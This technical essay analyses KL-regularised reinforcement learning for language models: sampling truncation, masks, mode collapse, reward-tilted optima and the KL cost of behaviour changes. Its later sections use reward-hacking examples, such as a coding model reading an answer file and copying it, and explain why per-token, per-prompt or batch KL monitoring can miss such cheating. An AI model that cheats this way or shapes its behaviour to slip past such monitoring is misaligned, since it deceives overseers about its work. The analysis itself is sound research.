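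Truncation can also affect reinforcement learning, because training uses sampled outputs. *Stale but Stable* (2026) studies training in which one program generates answers while another updates the weights. If the first uses top-p sampling and the second uses the full softmax, some tokens that are possible in the second have zero probability in the first, and the usual correction for differences between the programs is no longer mathematically justified. Developers can apply the same truncation in both programs or turn it off. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* turned it off, so their samples came from the full vocabulary. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) instead builds a top-p mask into the policy, using a periodically updated copy of the policy.

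While a token is below the sampling cutoff in one context, it never appears in the training samples for that context, but an update for another context can raise it above the cutoff.

Truncating the reference distribution inside the KL calculation causes a different problem, because reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a token that has zero probability in the reference. *STAR* (2026) reports a related failure in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Training collapsed when the loss was a reverse KL over only the larger model's top-k tokens, which *STAR* attributes to unstable training signals on the tokens outside that set. A forward KL over the same top-k tokens remained stable because it ignores the other tokens.

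### Masks, length limits and rounding

A mask removes chosen tokens regardless of their probability. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes this as adding log 0, or minus infinity, to a logit before the softmax, which makes the probability exactly zero. In grammar-constrained generation, a program works out at every step which tokens could continue a valid output, such as a data file, and masks the rest. The file's text fields may still hold any sentence, so a grammar usually restricts the form of an output much more than its content.

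The dialogue system in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) picks a conversational strategy from a fixed list of labels and then writes what to say. During training, a mask restricts the label to the list for both the old and new versions of the policy, while the text that follows uses the full vocabulary. The system therefore cannot choose a label outside the list, but it can still write a sentence that carries out an unlisted strategy.

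A mask can eliminate a behaviour entirely when the behaviour needs a specific action. If an agent can delete files only through one command, and a mask forbids that command, the agent cannot get around the mask by rephrasing. Developers can use such masks as a safeguard. Forbidding a single token in free text achieves much less, because other tokens can usually spell the same word and other words can express the same idea.

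The KL can stay finite if the policy has the mask, whether or not the base model does. If only the base model has it, the KL is infinite for any policy that sometimes uses a forbidden token.

A length limit rules out any longer output. *Stale but Stable* caps answers at 32,000 tokens in its training runs, so a proof that needs 50,000 cannot appear in full, although a shorter proof of the same theorem might. The limit is set in the program rather than the weights, so raising it makes longer outputs possible again. An agent that can save its notes and continue in a new output may avoid the limit altogether. If both models have the same cap, its only effect on the KL is that the sum over tokens stops there.

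Rounding can also produce zeros. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format float32 is about 1.4 × 10^−45, whose natural logarithm is about −103. Softmax programs normally subtract the highest logit before taking exponentials, so a token's probability rounds to zero if its logit is more than about 103 below the highest. A gap of 30 is too small for this to happen. In the 16-bit format float16, the threshold is a gap of only about 17, so a softmax computed entirely in that format could give zero probability to tokens whose probability in the example above is small but positive.

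Underflow mostly affects code that converts logits into plain probabilities and samples from them. Training code usually computes log probabilities directly, as the logit minus the logarithm of the sum. Float32 can easily store a log probability of −110, so the KL calculation doesn't run into a zero. Underflow at −103 nats would also have no noticeable effect on sampling, since a token with that log probability would come up about once in 10^45 draws. At −17 nats, a token would come up about once in 24 million draws, which is often enough to matter for a widely used service.

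### Output layers that can reach zero

The support guarantee would have real content only if the base model did not use a softmax output. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats full support as a drawback for some applications and proposes sparsemax, which returns the probability distribution closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. This distribution often gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. For logits of 4, 2 and −1, sparsemax gives the first token a probability of 1 and the other two 0.

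*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) explains the difference between softmax and sparsemax by showing that both choose the distribution with the highest average score minus a penalty on its shape. Softmax's penalty is the negative of the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. This penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so giving even the lowest-scoring token a tiny probability always improves the total. Sparsemax's penalty is quadratic and has a finite slope at zero, so a token with a low enough score gets zero probability.

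Martins and colleagues trained language models with entmax, a family of functions that includes softmax and sparsemax. Their training loss stays finite when an observed word has probability zero, so the model can learn from data how many words to exclude. The sparsemax loss on a word reaches zero once the word's score exceeds all others by one, while the softmax loss stays positive for any finite lead. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, becomes infinite if even one word that occurs has probability zero. Martins and colleagues therefore proposed replacements, one of which adds a small constant to every probability.

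If developers used such a model as the reference for a KL penalty, the second premise of the vacuity argument would be false. The support guarantee would exclude every string with a zero-probability token in training, in the KL and at deployment. But it would exclude a behaviour only if every string that carried it out contained such a token.

Softmax models cannot exactly express most distributions over their vocabulary, a restriction that people sometimes mistake for a limit on support. It arises because the hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, for example, 4,096 numbers determine all the logits at a position, so the logits cannot vary independently.

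A small example shows why a low-rank output layer creates no zeros. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, and three tokens have logits −h, 0 and h. The middle token's probability is highest at h = 0, where it is one third. At h = 5 it is 0.007, and it keeps falling as h grows, but no finite h makes it zero. A low-rank output layer can therefore stop a token from becoming likely in a given context, and can keep a policy from matching π* exactly, with or without a KL penalty. Every string still remains in the support.

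## When reverse-KL training concentrates on a rare mode

If every permitted string stays in the support, the important question is how training divides probability among them. According to a common rule of thumb, minimising reverse KL is mode-seeking, so it concentrates probability on one cluster of probable outcomes, while minimising forward KL is mass-covering, so it spreads probability over all of them.

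The rule comes from a textbook example. Suppose a target distribution has two equal Gaussian peaks, at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to this target can either sit on one peak or be wide enough to straddle both.

| Fitted distribution | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow Gaussian on one peak | 0.69 | 35 |
| Wide Gaussian over both peaks | 5.8 | 1.1 |
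| Two Gaussians, one on each peak | 0 | 0 |

Reverse KL averages over samples from the fitted distribution. The narrow Gaussian's samples all land on one peak, where the target has half the Gaussian's density, so the divergence is ln 2. No samples land on the other peak, so missing it adds nothing. The wide Gaussian often produces samples in the gap between the peaks, where the target has almost no probability, and these make its reverse KL large. Forward KL averages over samples from the target, and half of those land on the peak that the narrow Gaussian misses.

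The picture suggests that reverse-KL training of a language model will concentrate on one mode and drop the rest. If the peaks held 90% and 10% of the target, a narrow Gaussian would have a reverse KL of 0.11 nats on the larger peak and 2.30 on the smaller, so the larger peak would be the better fit. But the target of training is π*, and its largest peak may be a rare mode of the base model π0.

GX-Chen and colleagues also question whether training has to concentrate on a single mode. The single Gaussian settles on one peak because it cannot match both. When they replaced it with a distribution that can set the probability of each outcome separately, minimising either divergence reproduced the whole target. They treat large language models as similarly flexible. On their account, the number of modes a well-trained policy keeps depends mainly on how many π* has, which depends on the rewards,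 the base model and β.

### The ratio between two outputs

To compare two outputs under π*, write out the formula π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z for each and divide one by the other. Z cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log( π*(y1) / π*(y2) ) = log( π0(y1) / π0(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / β

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible output. The ratio for any pair of outputs is easy to calculate, because it requires only their rewards and base probabilities.

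When two outputs have the same reward, as in RLVR, where every correct answer typically gets 1, the last term is zero and π* keeps the base model's ratio. If one correct proof is 15 times as probable as another before training, it is still 15 times as probable under π*, whatever the value of β. Both proofs gain probability as wrong answers lose it, so the rarer one can still become much more common than it was. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty also preserves the ratio between outputs with equal rewards. With that penalty, the optimum is β × π0(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

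Unequal rewards have a much larger effect when β is small. Suppose two outputs are equally probable under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward output is e, or about 2.7, times as probable under π*. At the common setting of β = 0.001, it is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as probable. In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a learned reward model gave average scores between 10.9 and 15.6, so a gap of 0.1 on that scale could easily be an error in the reward model. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, produces the same exponential concentration if the bonus has an equally small coefficient.

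When the better output is also the rarer one, the two terms have opposite signs, and β determines which of them is larger. The outputs are equally probable under π* when

β = ( r(y2) − r(y1) ) / ( log π0(y1) − log π0(y2) )

GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case with 100 possible outputs and two peaks in the reward. The common peak has a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, and the rare peak has a reward of 1.0 and a base log-probability of −5.95. The gap is 1.90 nats, so the base model produces the common output about 6.7 times as often as the rare one. The optimal policy favors the rare output when β is below 0.25 / 1.90 ≈ 0.13 and the common output when β is above it.

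| β | Log base ratio, rare to common | Reward gap / β | Rare output's probability under π*, relative to the common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | −1.90 | 1.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | −1.90 | 2.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | −1.90 | 25.0 | about 10^10 |

They then trained a small policy on this problem, starting from a uniform distribution and making 3,000 updates with 32 samples each. As the formula predicts, the trained policy favoured the common peak at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

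A rare output therefore overtakes a common one only if

r(rare) − r(common) > β × ( log π0(common) − log π0(rare) )

This condition gives the KL penalty a real effect that the support guarantee lacks. If β is large, a rare behaviour needs a large reward advantage to overtake a more common one. However, the log-probability deficit grows slowly as outputs become rarer, and a small β reduces the reward advantage needed to overcome it. A behaviour that is a million times as rare as its rival has a deficit of 13.8 nats, so at β = 0.001 a reward advantage of 0.014 is enough.

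The same ratio applies to whole modes. If all the outputs in a mode have the same reward, we can add up their probabilities and use the total in place of π0(y). If their rewards differ, the mode's effective reward is

β × log( average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs in that mode )

Suppose 1% of the outputs in a mode have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. The mode's average reward is 0.01, but its effective reward is 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.995 at β = 0.001. π* can therefore concentrate on a mode because of a few excellent outputs, and it then puts nearly all of the mode's probability on them.

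A rare mode holds most of the probability under π* only if it outweighs all the other outputs combined. Dymetman calculates the β needed to reach a chosen success rate when correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. For a target of 90%, β has to be 0.45 if the base model is right half the time and 0.23 if it is right 10% of the time. By the same formula, β has to be 0.088 if the base model is right once in 10,000 attempts. The same β can therefore specify very different success rates for different base models, and Dymetman considers the target success rate easier to interpret than β. Even when the base success rate drops from one in two to one in 10,000, β only has to fall by a factor of about five to reach the same target.

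### Full support does not prevent collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula for π*. It trains two models against each other. A generator rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution to make it wrong, and a process reward model classifies each step as correct or incorrect. The generator gets a reward of +1 if the reward model labels a wrong step as correct, 0 if it labels the wrong step as incorrect, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct.

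The paper's appendix proves the familiar result that π* has full support if the base model does, and states as a corollary that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The corollary is true only if collapse means some probabilities are exactly zero. A policy that gives one output a probability of 0.999999 can still have full support, but almost all its samples would be identical, which is what people usually mean by collapse.

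We can apply the ratio formula with the paper's KL coefficient of 0.01. Suppose one wrong step fools the judge 50% of the time and another fools it 60% of the time, so their expected rewards differ by 0.1. Let the second be one-tenth as probable as the first under the base model. With the KL penalty alone, π* makes the second 0.1 × e^10, or about 2,200, times as probable as the first. If one step always fooled the judge and another, equally probable under the base model, never did, the ratio would be e^100.

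The training objective also contains an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, which the proof leaves out. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this combination. With an entropy coefficient η, the log ratio becomes

( β × log( π0(y1) / π0(y2) ) + r(y1) − r(y2) ) / ( β + η )

The bonus therefore halves the log ratio here, so the step that fools the judge more often is about 47 times as probable as the other, instead of 2,200 times. Because the numerator does not contain η, an entropy bonus of any size changes the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities but not which output is more probable. With equal rewards, the bonus brings the rarer output's probability closer to the common one's but never above it.

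According to the appendix, a small KL coefficient concentrates the optimum near the highest-scoring actions, which is hard to reconcile with the corollary. The game may still have some protection against collapse, because the judge can learn to catch a trick that the generator repeats, which lowers the trick's reward. Ordinary training with a fixed reward would lack this protection. In the paper's examples, the generator moves from a miscount of odd numbers at step 500 to a subtle error in averaging probabilities at step 3,000, but the examples do not show how varied its errors were at either point.

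### Why trained policies concentrate further than π*

When all correct answers have the same reward, π* keeps them in their original proportions, but trained policies often don't. GX-Chen and colleagues asked the small language model Qwen2.5-3B to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either answer got a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and everything else got 0. They ran standard training with several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03. All but one of the runs ended up producing only one answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. Under π*, both answers would remain and 1 would still be more likely, so all of these collapsed runs departed from π*, and those that settled on 2 also reversed the base model's preference.

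Dymetman attributes this kind of collapse mainly to limits on what a network can represent. Of all the policies that are always correct, the filtered model (the base model restricted to correct outputs) has the smallest KL from the base model, so it scores highest among them on the objective. But the network may be unable to represent the filtered model, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Training can then only produce a different policy.

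His five-output example shows how this changes the result. The base model gives the outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model therefore gives the correct outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. He compares it with three other policies. Their scores on the training objective J can be calculated from their success rates and their KL from the base model.

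| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Correct | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Filtered model with 7% errors | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| First output only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

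The filtered model has the highest score in every column. If the network cannot represent it, the best of the other three policies depends on β. At β = 0.1 it is the filtered model with 7% errors, which keeps the correct outputs in their original proportions. At β = 0.05 the lopsided policy scores higher, because its five-percentage-point advantage in accuracy now outweighs the extra KL. At β = 0.01 the best is the policy that always gives the first output, the rarest of the five under the base model. A policy that always gave the second output would score higher still, so rarity is not an advantage here. But when the choice is limited to a few policies, training can favour a rare output over an equally rewarded common one, which π* never does.

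This choice might arise in real networks because the filtered model is hard to represent and a single answer is easy. To produce one fixed answer, a network only has to make the right token likely at each position. The filtered model multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by the factor by which that token changes the chance of a correct finish. To match it, the network would need to compute at every step how likely the base model is to finish correctly from there, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no standard language model can match the filtered model. He presents the link between this difficulty and collapse as an unproved qualitative prediction.

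He illustrates the prediction with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it has no direct access to the first.

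At β = 0.5, the trained policy still used about 19 different sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. It put 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences that the policy now rarely produced. In a repetition with eight other base models, the policies again became almost always correct and much less varied.

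The restricted memory explains why the policy loses most of the correct sequences, but not why it ends up with only one. The network can represent a policy that produces 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions. That policy is always correct and has a lower KL from the base model than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the objective at every positive β. The collapse from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path of training. Dymetman also tested a policy with full memory, which could represent the filtered model exactly, and training from the base model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

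Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an account of that path. They consider a policy that picks one of several outcomes through a softmax, with one logit for each outcome, and train it to maximise average reward in very small steps. The gradient for outcome i is p_i × a_i, where p_i is its current probability and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. The log ratio between outcomes i and j therefore changes at the rate

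p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Training samples common outcomes more often, so each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gains faster.

If two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and a wrong answer has 0.50, the average reward is 0.5 and A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.10. A starts out 1.5 times as probable as B. By the equation, A is 4.8 times as probable as B when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and about 13 times as probable when it has fallen to 0.1%. The growth slows down in this example because the advantage of both correct answers shrinks as the wrong one disappears, although Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. If every outcome had the same reward from the start, all the advantages would be zero and the ratios would not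 change.

Sinha and colleagues also claim that their equation holds under KL regularisation, but their proof has no KL term, and adding one changes the result. The reward r_i in the advantage then becomes r_i − β log( p_i / π0_i ), which falls as the policy raises an outcome above its base probability. The updates balance when this quantity is the same for every outcome, which happens exactly at π*. So collapse beyond π* is not inevitable with a KL penalty in their idealised setting.

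The equation still helps explain the early part of a run when β is small. The push that separates A from B is proportional to the share of wrong answers, and the pull back towards the base ratio is proportional to β. At β = 0.001, the push is much stronger until errors become very rare, and by then A may be far ahead. The pull on B's logit is also proportional to B's own probability, so an answer that has almost disappeared recovers slowly. The stronger pull at a moderate β could explain why starting there helped in Dymetman's test.

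In a small grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and only seven to the second. They trained a policy using GRPO with an entropy bonus. The policy found both destinations early on, but by the end almost every path it took led to the first. That share was well above the 83% the first destination would get if the bonus spread probability evenly over all 42 paths. In a language model, many wordings can lead to the same answer, and an answer with more wordings could have a similar advantage at the start.

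### Changing the reward to keep several modes

If π* depends on the rewards, developers can change the rewards to get a π* with several modes. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good output and picks as an anchor, z, the good output that is most probable under the base model. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every output y above it gets

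r(z) + β × ( log π0(z) − log π0(y) )

The second term in this reward cancels the differences in base probability between good outputs, so π0(z) × exp(r(z)/β) is the same for all of them, and π* gives them equal probability.

In their two-peak example, suppose the threshold is 0.7 and β is 0.1. The common peak is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.75. The rare peak's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.90, or 0.94, because at this β its original reward would have made it more likely than the common peak. When β is small, an equally rewarded answer needs only a small bonus to become as likely as the anchor. At β = 0.001, an answer 15 times as rare as the anchor needs 0.0027.

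In their October 2025 preprint, GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task of choosing 1 or 2. In many runs with MARA, the model learned to give the two answers almost equally often, and it was correct as often as in the runs without MARA. This is direct evidence that MARA's reward can prevent collapse in a language model, although the task has only two acceptable answers.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer real users' requests, using rewards from a learned reward model. To evaluate it, they had the model write ten answers to each prompt in a separate set and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO is another standard training algorithm, and MARA changes only the rewards RLOO receives.

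| Model | Training reward | Score from the second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

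These gains are less clear. With the usual reverse-KL penalty, MARA raised the number of distinct answers from 3.88 to 4.14, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.24, so the difference could be chance. The forward-KL version did better on both this measure and the second reward model's score, leading RLOO by roughly two standard errors on each. No trained model's answers were as varied in meaning as the base model's.

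The same preprint applies MARA to models that write chemical formulas as text, where the aim is to find many different promising molecules. With the settings in the main comparison, MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from the standard method's 6,569 to 6,834 on one task, and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder one. At one of the other tuning parameter values reported in the appendix, the standard method found more molecules than MARA on the harder task.

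MARA's target may also be unsuitable for long answers. It gives every string above the threshold the same probability, and a correct proof has far more awkward wordings than natural ones. Unless the reward model scores awkward wordings below the threshold, the optimal policy would usually produce awkward ones. In the experiments, training could reinforce only strings that the policy produced, so it may never have come close to that optimum.

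Sinha and colleagues work with outcomes, such as final answers, and ignore differences in wording. Their method divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency, which removes the advantage that common outcomes get from being sampled more often. Without a KL penalty, the policy in their idealised setting settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 would have probabilities of 43% and 57%, however rare either was under the base model. A KL penalty would pull these probabilities back towards the base model's proportions.

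They tested the method on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions, using Gemma-3 4B, another small language model, with a KL penalty towards the original model. In a task about cause and effect, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid solutions after standard GRPO training and 44% after training with the adjusted rewards. The figures were 32% and 90% in a task about reconstructing stacks of blocks, and 10% and 61% in one about logical expressions. These figures compare trained models, so they do not measure how much coverage GRPO lost relative to the base model.

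In practice, the program estimates each outcome's frequency from a small group of samples and limits how much it scales up a reward. With a group of 16 and a lower limit of 0.2 on the estimated frequency, a solution that appears once gets five times its normal reward, while one that never appears gets none.

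## What a rare behaviour costs in KL

When β is small, a slight advantage in reward can make training favour a rare mode over a common one. The KL from the base model rises as the rare mode takes over, so developers might expect to notice the change by monitoring the KL. The smallest possible rise depends only on how often the behaviour occurs before and after training.

### The minimum cost

Let p be the total probability of a behaviour, such as cheating on a test, under the base model, and q its total probability under the policy. For an output y that shows the behaviour, the policy's probability is q times y's share of the policy's cheating outputs. The base model's probability is p times y's share of its own cheating outputs. The log ratio in the KL is therefore ln(q/p) plus the log ratio of the two shares. The same holds for honest outputs, with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p. Averaging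 over the policy's outputs gives

KL(π||π0) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) + q × K_in + (1 − q) × K_out

K_in is the KL between the two models' distributions over cheating outputs, and K_out is the KL between their distributions over honest ones. Neither can be negative, so the minimum cost of moving a behaviour from p to q is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) derives the same minimum from the data-processing inequality, which states that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the transformation records only whether each output shows the behaviour.

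A policy reaches the minimum if it multiplies the probability of every output that shows the behaviour by q/p and the probability of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). To raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to 50%, it multiplies the probabilities in the first group by 500,000 and roughly halves those in the second. The proportions within each group stay the same, so K_in and K_out are zero. The reward-tilted distribution π* has this form if the behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With such a reward, the optimal policy therefore makes the behaviour more frequent with the lowest possible KL.

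| Frequency under the policy | Cost from 1 in 100 (nats) | Cost from 1 in a million (nats) | Cost from 1 in a trillion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.5 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

The KL needed to make a behaviour certain grows with the logarithm of its rarity. A one-in-a-trillion behaviour therefore needs only twice as much as a one-in-a-million behaviour, which needs 13.8 nats. Whether 13.8 nats is a serious obstacle depends on β. The penalty is only 0.014 units of reward at β = 0.001, but it is 1.38 at β = 0.1. A reward between 0 and 1 can't offset a penalty of 1.38, so π* gives the behaviour a probability of only about 2%.

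Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that its KL from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,360, this bound is 6.2 nats, the same KL as raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 50%. However, 1,360 draws have only about a 0.14% chance of including that behaviour, so best-of-n would show it at most 0.14% of the time, even if it always had the highest reward. Another policy with a KL of 6.2 nats could show it 50% of the time, which is more than 300 times as often.

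### Dropping behaviours costs little

If a policy stops producing outputs that hold a share m of the base model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, every remaining output becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable, so the policy's KL from the base model is −ln(1 − m). More generally, when a distribution is restricted to an event, its KL from the original is minus the logarithm of the event's probability. Kozma and Samotij (2021) use this identity to study random graphs in *Lower tails via relative entropy*.

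Abandoning half of what the base model does gives a KL of 0.69 nats, abandoning 90% gives 2.3, and abandoning 99% gives 4.6. The table also lists 4.6 nats for making a one-in-a-hundred behaviour certain, which is the same change because it means abandoning the other 99%.

Removing a behaviour can take much less KL than restoring it. Suppose a base model warns about side effects in half of its answers on medicines. Removing every warning gives a KL of 0.69 nats from the base model. If a later stage of training starts from a model that gives the warning once in a million answers, and measures KL from that model, restoring the warning to half of the answers gives a KL of 6.2 nats. A small KL is therefore weak evidence that a policy has kept the base model's good behaviours.

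Changing the probability of a very rare behaviour usually has little effect on the KL divergence. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a failure with a probability of one in a million is a serious risk for a system that answers billions of queries. Removing such a failure adds only a millionth of a nat to the KL divergence, so the KL penalty is not an obstacle. Removal is difficult because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. The KL penalty also does little to stop such a failure from becoming more common. Making it a hundred times as likely adds about 0.0004 nats, but would mean 100,000 failures per billion queries instead of 1,000.

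### How a small figure can hide a sharp change

The KL of an output is a sum over its tokens, so nearly all of it can come from the point where the policy enters a mode, as in the earlier example of a plan to cheat. Suppose a base coding model opens the file with the expected answers once in a million attempts. A policy that opens it half the time adds 6.2 nats of KL at that choice, and adds no more if it then copies the answers and explains them as the base model would after opening the file.

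Making the whole behaviour certain takes as little as 13.8 nats of KL only if the base model tends to continue the behaviour once it has begun, as it usually does with rare modes. If it instead had a 10% chance of returning to honest work at each of the next 50 steps, only about one attempt in 190 would reach the end. The complete behaviour would then be 190 times as rare, and making it certain would take 19.1 nats.

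Many training programs report KL per token, which makes the same change look smaller in longer outputs. A total of 13.8 nats averages 0.14 per token over 100 tokens and 0.0014 over 10,000. A developer who holds the average at 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 1 nat in a 100-token answer but 100 nats in a 10,000-token answer. A total of 100 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain even if its base probability was e^−100, or about one in 10^43. If answers become longer during training, as they often do in models that reason before answering, the total KL grows even when the per-token KL stays constant.

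Averaging KL over prompts can hide a change even more effectively. A policy might always cheat on one prompt in 1,000, perhaps because only those tasks leave the answers readable, and behave exactly like the base model on the rest. If the base model cheats once in a million attempts on those tasks, the policy's KL is 13.8 nats on them but only 0.014 nats averaged over all prompts.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a version of the minimum for such averages, which implies that the average KL is at least the two-outcome KL between the average frequencies. If the base model cheats once in a million attempts on every prompt, a policy that cheats in 0.1% of attempts overall must have an average KL of at least 0.006 nats. The policy reaches this minimum by cheating equally often on every prompt. Concentrating the cheating on one prompt in 1,000 raises the average KL to 0.014 nats, more than twice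 the minimum, but this would still look negligible in a training log. The average KL therefore limits how often the behaviour occurs overall but does little to limit which prompts it occurs on.

Estimating KL from a finite batch can also hide the change. If a one-in-a-million behaviour has risen to 1%, the reverse KL of 0.08 nats is an average of two very different values. An output that shows the behaviour has a log ratio of 9.2, and any other output has a log ratio of −0.01. A batch of 64 outputs has a 53% chance of containing no example of the behaviour, in which case the estimate is −0.01 nats, which looks like no change.

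### Where the budget does limit a policy

A KL budget does restrict sufficiently improbable outputs. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a simple bound. The terms q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) in the minimum cost are never below −ln 2, and the term −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. A policy with a KL of K nats must therefore satisfy

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The denominator is the behaviour's rarity in nats. The table compares this bound with the exact maximum for a budget of 10 nats.

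| Behaviour | Base log-probability (nats) | Highest frequency for 10 nats | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | −13.8 | 76% | 77% |
| One in a trillion | −27.6 | 39% | 39% |
| Printing a particular random key of 40 letters and digits | −165 | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| One exact string of ordinary prose, about 1,000 tokens | −1,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| A 1,000-token string at the floor calculated earlier | −42,000 | 0.024% | 0.025% |

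The random key has only one correct form, and a base model that has never seen it can only guess each of the 40 characters. Most behaviours have many forms, so a one-in-a-million way of cheating may consist of answers whose exact wordings each have a log-probability below −1,000 nats. A policy that always cheats then has a reverse KL of 13.8 nats if it keeps the base model's variety of wording, but more than 1,000 nats if it always uses exactly the same words. At β = 0.001, the penalties are 0.014 and more than 1 unit of reward.

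The KL penalty is therefore much larger for a fixed long text than for a behaviour. This helps explain why it can keep a model's writing varied and fluent without preventing a change in what the model does.

Even for the exact string at −1,000 nats, the KL budget limits how often the string can appear more than it limits the factor by which its probability can rise. At 1% of outputs, the string is about e^995 times as probable as it was under the base model. An output this frequent has a small effect on average reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its effect could be enormous if rewards have no upper limit.

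### Unbounded reward at almost no KL

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (July 2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examine what happens when the distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential.

Their construction uses the same reweighting as the minimum KL above. It raises the combined frequency of all outputs with a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs then contribute at least c to the average reward, because each has a reward of at least t. The KL is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is their original combined frequency. If the tail is heavy, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases, while these outputs still contribute at least c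 to the average reward.

The table shows the construction with c = 10 for two kinds of tail. In the heavy tail, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and in the light tail it is e^−t.

| Threshold t | Frequency of rewards above t under the policy | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

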